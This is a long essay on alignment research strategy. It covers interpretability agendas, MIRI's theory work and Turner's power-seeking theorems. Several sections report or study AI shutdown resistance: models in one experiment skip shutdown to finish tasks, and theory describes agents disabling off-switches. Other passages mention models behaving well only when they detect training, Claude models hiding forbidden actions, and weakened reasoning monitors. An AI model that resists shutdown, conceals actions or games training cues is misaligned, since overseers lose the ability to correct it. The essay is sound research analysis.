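Christiano proposed a stricter standard in the discussion of Soares's survey. He wanted difficulties to be concrete, though not necessarily formal. Researchers should be able to give examples of a difficulty, explain how it makes particular approaches fail, and revise their view if they are wrong about where it appears. He didn't think the sharp left turn met this standard yet, because nobody had shown him a series of plausible approaches that all failed on it. Researchers can use this standard to find mistakes in problem-led work without running an experiment.

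### Rubies and diamonds

Economists have tested something close to the selection model. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, ran an online experiment with 180 participants. Players in groups of five faced five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60% chance of being a topaz, the least valuable kind, and a 20% chance each of being a ruby or a diamond. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw every gem the group had uncovered, and then chose again. Each player earned the full value of both choices, even if others chose the same mountain. In most of the 720 rounds, the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem before play began.

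Revealing a diamond helped and revealing a topaz had no significant effect, but revealing a ruby did harm. Groups shown a ruby explored 38.6 percentage points less of the hidden mountains than groups with no information, and earned about 5% less. In rounds that contained a diamond, they were 56% less likely to find one.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic. In one version of the game a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. A player who takes the known ruby twice earns 12. Suppose instead that she explores alone. If she finds a topaz she goes back to the ruby on her second turn, and if she finds a diamond she stays with it. Her expected earnings are

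0.6 × (1 + 6) + 0.2 × (6 + 6) + 0.2 × (11 + 11) = 11.

She does better with the ruby, and so does everyone else who reasons this way. But when the players know nothing, they spread out over all five mountains and then all take the best gem anyone found, which earns them about 13 each on average. Knowing about the ruby stops them from producing information for one another.

The effect occurs only when the known option is better for an individual than exploring alone, but a search by the whole group would be more profitable. If diamonds are too rare, the group does best by taking the ruby, and if they are common enough, individuals explore without encouragement. The players also have to be able to share a find. When the experimenters let only three players profit from a mountain, the ruby no longer reduced earnings, and exploration fell by only about 20 points. When only one player could profit,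 the effect disappeared.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found the same pattern in research on the genes that cause diseases. They compared diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, but nothing better, with diseases that had only weak leads. The diseases with better leads were 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough in the simplest comparison, and 16 points less likely in the paper's headline estimate. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. Scientists didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, early work found only weak leads, and scientists identified the cause in 1991 after a similar number of publications.

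In the part of the study closest to tool-led research, the economists used the laboratory mouse to check that the early leads were causing the delay. Scientists tend to study a human gene sooner if mice have a version of it, because the experiments are cheaper. The convenience of a tool therefore partly determines which leads turn up first for a disease, and diseases that got middling leads for this reason also had fewer breakthroughs.

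The experiment supports the selection model better than it supports flinching. The players who took the ruby knew it wasn't a diamond, and they were choosing sensibly for themselves. If the result carries over to alignment, methods that plainly fail do little harm, and methods that partly work are more worrying. A probe that catches 95% of instructed lies could keep more people away from other approaches than one that does little better than chance.

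But the game differs from alignment in three important ways. The players knew what the revealed gem was worth, whereas nobody knows how much Bob's results are worth, so alignment researchers could be crowding around the equivalent of a topaz. The players also knew that one gem in five was a diamond. If the chance of solving the core problem directly is as small as some pessimists believe, everyone should take the ruby under the economists' own model, which is close to Kwa's defence of tractability. Finally, the whole group learned what a mountain held after a single turn, whereas Alice needed months to learn that she had no traction and may never have written it up for others.

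One genetic finding is mildly encouraging. The effect was strong for diseases with few researchers, at 17 percentage points, but not detectable for those with the most. Alignment has grown a lot, which might weaken the effect if newcomers compete for credit instead of joining Bob.

### Problem-led theory at MIRI

MIRI is the natural place to look for evidence that problem-led work does any better. Its theorists tried to describe from first principles how an ideal agent should reason and decide. They asked how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it should choose when others can predict its choice. They thought that developing AI without this understanding would be like building rockets without a theory of gravity, though they didn't expect anyone to build an AI system directly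 from the answers. Soares compared the danger to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed this agenda. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of MIRI's theory only about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, or about 20% if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms to design or repair a real AI system, and few AI researchers strongly advocated the approach. He saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

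His doubts about whether the theory would apply have held up well so far. Companies built today's leading systems by training large networks on human data, without a theory of ideal agency. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, an early contributor to MIRI's mathematics called that work an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection between it and the AI systems now in development.

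Progress was also slow. Soares estimated in 2022 that, at the rate of the previous decade, research of this kind would take about a century to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He put the number of people trying at between three and six, and wondered whether fifty might do it much sooner. Others in the discussion of *What Just Happened* also argued that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find theories of intelligence like those in physics. A sceptic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for such theories. Someone replied that physics must have looked too complicated before Newton, but conceded that some fields have never become simple.

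Kwa's recollections about hiring also make it unclear how far MIRI started from the problem. Yudkowsky has said that MIRI deliberately worked in some areas because strict formal criteria would expose wrong answers there, which made them suitable for training people. His critic in that exchange replied that this approach had helped MIRI define several problems but that the solutions lay elsewhere. Defenders of problem-led research can therefore say that MIRI's record doesn't properly test their approach. The drawback of this defence is that if even the organisation most committed to the hard problem chose its questions partly by whom it could hire and what it could check, other organisations will probably do the same.

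The formal criteria gave MIRI only some of the feedback it needed. A proof that a decision rule satisfies a definition doesn't show that the definition describes anything important about a real system. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced new research directions in which staff would build software to test their intuitions and repeat the process quickly. The aim was still "deconfusion", MIRI's term for becoming less confused about basic concepts. MIRI still declined to work on making current systems more robust, because it expected an AGI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align. It had kept its question and looked for a better method, as problem-led researchers are supposed to do, but it eventually lost most of its hope of solving alignment in time.

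Participants in the discussion of *What Just Happened* disagreed about how much harm a failure like this does. One said that MIRI's plan failed gracefully, because it began with theory instead of spending large sums on systems that nobody understood. Another objected that MIRI had intended for years to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. If so, the plan failed gracefully only because the theory never got far enough for anyone to try building the AI.

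Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the theory. He thought few other funders would support it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if he had underestimated the theory's importance. He wanted enough of the work to continue that people could find out whether he had, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

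## The case for fixing the goal and letting tests choose the tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team did roughly the opposite of MIRI. It kept its people and their skills but gave up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a safety goal first, finding a task that measures progress toward it, and then using whatever method does best on that task.

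### From a goal to a task

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes choosing a problem as a series of filters. The team starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well and keeps the problems on the critical path. It then keeps those that suit interpretability researchers, who are practised at manipulating a model's activations and working out why a model did something odd. Finally, it drops whatever it can't study on today's models.

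The order in which the filters are applied doesn't change which projects remain. A tool-led researcher who started with her skills and then honestly checked relevance would end up with the same list, so the real difference between the team and the people Wentworth criticises is that the team checks relevance at all. The last filter still removes many of the problems Wentworth cares about most, and the team usually advises waiting to work on these. For example, it considers detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but it knows too little about such models to study the problem productively now. Waiting is sensible if those models arrive some time before they become dangerous.

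Once the team has a problem, it writes down a theory of change, an account of how the work would help, and then picks a North Star and a proxy task. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang went through all these steps in a project the team supervised. They wanted better control over fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour. Sometimes every example in the training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Their North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. Their proxy task was to train a model on data with a misleading cue in every example, and to stop it learning the cue without changing the data.

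Several methods failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the updates that training makes to the model. The researchers eventually succeeded by deleting the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the concept. They kept the same goal throughout, though they changed methods repeatedly and also changed the data set.

The team judges a proxy task by imagining that they succeed at it and asking whether this would make them more confident of progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task. The researcher with the lie-detecting probe could imagine it scoring perfectly on instructed lies. If she would still have no idea whether it could catch a model lying on its own initiative, she should look for more natural cases. The team suggests asking models whether they faked their test results, though they admit there are good reasons to be suspicious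 of this task too.

This check takes almost no effort, and a researcher can do it before she has a result to defend. But it depends on a judgement of relevance, and Gao and Wentworth disagree about what is relevant, so both could apply the check correctly and reach opposite answers.

### Simple methods first

The team thinks interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards elaborate techniques. It recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first. Researchers can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, or begin its answer for it with words such as "My secret plan is". They can also train a probe, or steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. They should develop a new method only when these have failed on a task that matters, and then compare it with the old ones. They should do this even if they chose the problem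 because they thought only their own speciality could solve it.

The Google DeepMind team's best example is its study of shutdown resistance, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. In DeepMind's version of the experiment, a model runs a command to fetch one maths problem after another and has to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it receives a notice that the next call will shut it down, so it can't both allow the shutdown and finish the task. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next call immediately. They ran each variant of the experiment 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

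| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers found the explanation by reading what Gemini wrote. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. When the researchers clarified which instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The researchers didn't have to examine any model's internals, which would have been expensive with one as large as Gemini.

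The row of 100s supports only a narrow conclusion. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Palisade's own clarifications of the instructions worked less well, including when DeepMind tried them, and Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with DeepMind's clarification. Gemini also often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. In 89% of the non-compliant runs of the second version, it questioned whether the message was part of the real challenge. DeepMind concluded that this experiment is too noisy to reveal a survival drive, but did not rule one out.

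A commenter objected that the study had missed the interesting question. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Gemini seemed to be following this reasoning until a more explicit instruction outweighed it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a smarter system might find. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gave no evidence of a general desire to survive, which is different from protecting the current task. He thought people could probably avoid the worst outcomes if they can set a system's goals and limits by instruction. The commenter thought the danger would be about the same if a system reasoned anew in each conversation that it should avoid shutdown.

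They largely agreed about what Gemini had done but disagreed about which fear the experiment was meant to address, and a better method wouldn't have resolved that. DeepMind's North Star was to find out whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, and by that standard the study succeeded. Someone who took it to show that clear instructions will keep future systems from resisting shutdown would be substituting an easier problem, which the researchers explicitly warn against.

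Reading a model's reasoning may become a less useful first step. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A method minimalist would then turn to the activations, but would need someone to have already developed good methods for reading them.

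Nanda's team does consider new methods a high priority. Its way of discovering the need for them early is to make today's tasks artificially hard. For example, researchers could let only a weaker model read a model's outputs, and not read them themselves. This imitates a future in which people can't reliably interpret what a superhuman system writes.

### Two weeks of curiosity

The team also does exploratory work, in which researchers start without a proxy task and follow whatever looks interesting. It recommends starting with something that resembles future systems, such as the reasoning of a current frontier model. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and every few days the researchers ask what the main idea is. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show their insight is real. If they can't find one, they either extend the deadline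 once or try something else.

Researchers must state the final prediction in terms that don't depend on the tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. Probes, sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if researchers predict that a particular change will make the model behave differently and then find that it does.

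Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did this in another project the team supervised. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, measuring at each word how far the two models' predictions diverged:

Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to the next word *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the base model's. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. It turned out to be small almost everywhere, with the main peaks at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. The researchers guessed that it already knew how to backtrack but not when.

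They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Someone who distrusted the divergence measure could still accept this result. The researchers chose the task after they had the idea, which the team allows. That would be risky if they could pick a test they had already passed, but they had to build something new that might have failed.

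Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives tasks a smaller role, as he finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and worries about focusing on them too much. In a project led by Christina Lu, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They had no concrete test until they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to that character. They could then test whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

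Nanda's team accepts that a strict two-week limit might have ended that project. It says Lindsey's group can relax the rules because the group has excellent research taste and is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model. Nanda's team doubts that many of its readers are in that position. People are poor judges of their own taste, so as a rough check, the team suggests that researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting consider switching to a project with a fixed task.

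### What the approach assumes

The team gives two reasons for its approach. Its main priority is that AGI goes well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks either reason is enough to justify some of the approach. A researcher who only wanted to understand networks would have less use for a North Star, but should still test her insights on objective tasks. The second reason depends only partly on when AGI will arrive. Even if AGI were twenty years away, the team would expect research with frequent feedback to progress faster, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

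In its replies to objections, the team also assumes that the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon. Otherwise, researchers would learn much less about the North Star from success on a current model. The team answers that anyone who expects very different systems should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work. That is true, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be correct.

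Richard Ngo objects to asking for a theory of change. He thinks open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific work, and that nobody can say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will matter. Before inventing mechanics, Newton could hardly have predicted what it would do for the world, and he would have done even worse if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda's team concedes that Ngo might be right and wants part of the field to work this way, but it thinks too many interpretability researchers already do because they enjoy it. It adds that people can work on a hard problem for years while changing their approach every two weeks.

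The Newton example has the same weakness as the scaling precedent, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded and forget those who failed. It does show that good research doesn't always need a theory of change. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries people, so it isn't a very safe guide either.

Ngo's deeper disagreement is with Rohin Shah, who thinks people can greatly reduce the risk through many partial improvements. Ngo compares such work to engineering and says it relies on "getting lucky". He prefers scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, where people could recognise success before relying on it. He also fears that pragmatic interpretability will drift from its purpose. For example, a project to stop models acting differently in tests could help fix them, but it could also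 end up producing evidence to persuade politicians.

Shah replied that Ngo's view of partial improvements is odd given that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah pictures success as an S-shaped curve. On the standard curve of this kind, a small improvement raises the chance of success *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so it raises *p* about 25 times as much when *p* is 50% as when *p* is 1%. Someone who thinks we are in the middle of the curve should therefore expect many modest projects to help. This assumes people can tell improvements from mistakes. Ngo isn't sure they can, and says he doesn't know whether most work outside interpretability and agent foundations does good or harm.

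### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares full understanding to a debugger, a program that lets a programmer inspect software as it runs. Without one, programmers print out a few values at a time and can form a misleading picture. He also thinks understanding carries over better to future systems. Someone who knows why an alignment method works may foresee its failure, unlike a programmer who toggles settings until the software works and has no idea when it will break again.

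Gao disagrees that this goal lacks feedback. One test uses written explanations of when each feature of a network is active. Researchers replace the real activations with those the explanations predict and measure how much worse the network performs. Another test is for circuits, small parts of the network thought to account for some behaviour. Researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with their average values and check whether the behaviour survives.

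A well-known circuit from 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao says the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

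These measures are better than asking whether a feature looks meaningful, because researchers check whether the network still works. But it is unclear how high a score would have to be to rule out scheming, since a rare and dangerous behaviour might depend on the part they haven't explained.

A commenter made a similar point in arguing that the goal is unattainable. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Even good but incomplete arguments are difficult to make in practice, partly because other components of a network often compensate when researchers remove one. The commenter also questioned whether work that settles for such arguments should be called ambitious, but liked most of the projects Gao listed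 and thought many of them more likely than pragmatic work to remain useful for very different AI systems.

Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than deeper understanding. If developers use an interpretability signal to decide which models to keep, they favour models whose bad reasoning doesn't trigger it. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let developers correct the cause. But the commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, and ten years is the entire period in which Nanda's team wants results.

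*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a middle way, in which developers train an AI assistant to understand the network for us. They would give it a task that requires knowledge of the network's internals, such as predicting the effect of changing them. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. Developers can measure whether the answers are right, as Nanda's team would want, and can improve the assistant with more data and computing power.

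The assistant might come close to the full understanding Gao wants, but people would see only its answers and the list of concepts. They would still need evidence that the concepts mean what they appear to mean, and that the assistant stays accurate on behaviour unlike anything in its training. People have much the same worries about the original model.

The ambitious goal regained some support in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread networks as more tangled than they are. His best-known example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall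 picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, estimating that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Goodfire also has more systematic evidence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's findings that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and that most neurons seem to have one main function. According to the same post, early interpretability researchers also hoped to anticipate problems in models nobody had built yet. Readable neurons would make full understanding easier to attempt, but Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

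Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to DeepMind's position. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. This is good evidence that interpretability researchers have urgent problems to work on, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Gao's goal is achievable.

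## Do results from familiar tools lead to better statements of the problem?

The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic changed their goals after years of work with much the same tools. Defenders of tool-led research expect such changes to happen often, because they think a researcher who keeps getting results will eventually see how to ask a better question. Two lines of theoretical work are old enough to test this. Alex Turner applied reinforcement learning theory to AI systems that cause damage or seek power. Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues applied complexity theory to supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

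Both lines of research went through several revisions. A revision can bring the question closer to the original problem, or it can just make the method more general. Researchers may not notice the difference, because either kind gives them something new to prove.

### Measuring impact

In spring 2018 Turner was a doctoral student preparing for a summer of work on impact measurement. The idea is to penalise an AI system for large side effects, so that people can still correct its goal if they specified it badly. But he had just published an argument that no clean solution existed. Even with a perfect list of side effects, a designer must decide which ones to blame on the system. A system penalised for every broken vase has a reason to stop people from breaking their own, while one penalised only for what is technically its fault has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases for it.

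In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Turner describes how he realised that he didn't know what impact was, and how he then worked it out. He had been thinking about Claude Shannon, who wrote a perfect chess-playing algorithm that needed unlimited computing power, and he tried giving himself similar advantages. Unlimited computing power didn't help, and neither did a perfect model of the world. Then he imagined having a utility function, a score for every outcome, that fully captured what people want. With that, it was almost obvious that a system has a bad impact when it reduces how much of that utility is still attainable.

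Nobody can write down such a function, so he had to drop the assumption. He tried penalising changes in the ability to achieve any goal at all, and called the result attainable utility preservation (AUP). He admits that he tidied up the story and needed weeks to understand why his equation worked.

The equation uses a standard quantity from reinforcement learning. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect under reward function *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. The designer supplies several of these auxiliary reward functions in addition to the main one, *R*. The penalty for an action is the amount by which it changes the totals, compared with doing nothing (∅):

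Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent then pursues the adjusted reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase lowers one of them to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.2. It would still break the vase to earn a reward of 1 if it had no other way, but it would walk around the vase if the detour cost less than 0.2.

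The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could hide without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method in five small grid worlds. The auxiliary reward functions were randomly generated, so they contained no information about which side effects to avoid.

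| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | AUP, learning by trial and error | AUP, planning with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase for reward, then putting it back to break | Passes | Passes | Passes |
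| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

As few as five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. On the off-switch test, which matters most for alignment, the method worked only for an agent with a perfect model that looked several steps ahead. The trial-and-error learner compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. Shutdown came two steps later, so an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch on its next move, and disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. If the only auxiliary goal were to stay on, worth 1 per step, the one-step comparison would give a penalty of 1 at the experiments' discount rate, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give about 250.

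This revision moved towards the original problem. Turner had been asking which changes in the world were the system's fault. He ended up asking how the system changes what it can achieve, which requires no theory of blame and covers resistance to shutdown without a special rule. But problem-led researchers could also claim this as a success, since he had the problem first and made progress by relaxing it. Reinforcement learning helped by giving him a ready definition of attainable utility, which he could compute.

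By 2022 he no longer considered AUP a solution. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called it "pointless for AGI alignment". He was still pleased that agents became cautious in complicated environments when they had to preserve their ability to pursue just one random goal, and he had no specific objection to AUP. He suspected that he had kept older ideas like it because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and that he could give them up once he had another reason for hope.

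He later gave a more concrete reason. In 2018 he had expected AGI to come from robots and game-playing agents trained on rewards. AUP addressed a problem with that kind of AI, but companies built language models instead. A robot that runs on a language model and understands a request to clean a room probably wouldn't smash the vases to finish sooner. Its owner might only need to ask it to check with her before doing anything drastic.

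Later work still uses the idea without that picture, though. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on how often bad outcomes occur over the long run.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

AUP left Turner puzzled about why protecting an agent's ability to pursue a few random goals should also protect its ability to pursue the goal people really want. Part of the answer had to be instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different final goals. Turner wanted to know why this should be true.

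He stopped trying to explain it in general and turned to tiny Markov decision processes. These model a world with a limited number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In one such world, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A and stays there. If it goes right, it can choose outcome B or C and stays there.

If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can give each outcome a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. A, B and C are then equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that cares mainly about the long run should go right if the best outcome is B or C, which is two thirds of the time. If A stands for shutdown and going right leads to 999 outcomes instead of two, shutdown is best for only one reward function in a thousand.

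Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula leaves out *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1). In the long run, the agent therefore has a power of 1/2 at A, where it has no choice left, and 2/3 where it can still choose between B and C.

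Developers don't draw rewards at random, so the published theorems count differently. Take any reward function, such as 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, and shuffle the numbers among the outcomes. A gets the highest number in two of the six arrangements, and B or C gets it in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that when an environment has certain symmetries, at least half of the arrangements favour the action that keeps more options open. They concluded that agents which maximise their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

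They also saw a weakness in the count, which treats every arrangement as equally likely. A developer who wants a system to accept shutdown will look for one of the unusual arrangements that favour it. Turner and colleagues replied that such arrangements may be hard to specify. That could well be true, but the theorems don't prove it.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The bigger problem is that the theorems are about optimal policies, meaning rules of behaviour that collect as much reward as possible. Developers train a network, and each reward makes it more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Writing down a reward function doesn't give them an optimal policy.

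Suppose the rewards are again 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the optimal policy is to go left. If the network happens to go right on its first few attempts and finds B, training strengthens the habit of going right, and the network may never find A. Even a network that does find A might have learned to head for something else that was near A during training. So we can't work out how many trained networks would go right just by counting the reward functions for which going right is optimal.

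*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. It considered any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. In its Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose each setting that leads to death has *n* rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two fatal settings share any of these. Then within each family of rearranged settings, at least *n* times as many lead to survival as to death.

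For a player that maximises utility, *n* is 2, because the designer can swap the value of death with that of either fruit. For a player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1, *n* is 5. The theorem doesn't cover a player that always chooses death, since no setting can redirect it.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget in this way. A useful general system is one that people can direct at many tasks, so developers would find it hard to avoid this property. This is a better reason to worry about real systems than any in the earlier paper.

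However, the condition also covers a player that ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This player survives two times in three, so it "tends to seek power" in the paper's sense without having any goals. Turner and Tadepalli removed an unrealistic assumption, but their theorem now also covers behaviour that nobody is afraid of. The theorem still counts possible settings, while anyone worried about a real system needs to know which settings developers will choose and what training will do with them.

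### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post in which he had explained the theory informally. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward does in training, and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his later essay on the subject. He said the follow-up with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically. In 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the original paper.

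In his retrospective, Turner says he thinks he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan advised him to develop an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The suggestion made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself it was more sensible to read more papers first. He now calls this a rationalisation. He stuck to problems with clear boundaries because "it felt good to knock out new theorems".

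This is very close to what Wentworth imagines Carol doing, but Turner is describing himself. His account is better evidence of flinching than a puzzle-game workshop, though it is only one case. He had also just become excited about a new approach, which may have made him unfair to his old work.

The new approach came from Quintin Pope's questions to Turner about how people acquire their values, rather than from another theorem. Pope asked, for example, why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves by stimulating their own reward circuits. If people can learn from rewards without making reward their goal, perhaps trained networks can too. Turner thought this line of thinking had about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment, which was enough for him to risk his reputation on it. His years with reinforcement learning may have helped him appreciate Pope's questions.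 But his theorems rested on an assumption about what reward does to a learner, and proving more of them would not have shown him that the assumption was wrong.

A reader of the retrospective thought Turner was being too harsh. The reader, who had also given up on impact measures, thought people might use the power-seeking theory to design systems without incentives to seek power. The reader had often shown the paper to researchers at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. Turner asked whether anyone could imagine a future historian writing that alignment might not have been solved without his theorems, though he admitted that it is easy to belittle research this way. Persuading sceptics is a benefit, but a questionable one if the result misleads them about how training works.

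Philosophers have since examined what the theorems would have to show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the third claim.

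*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion. It finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but says the idea may not predict much, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive for the kind of agent people fear most, one with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

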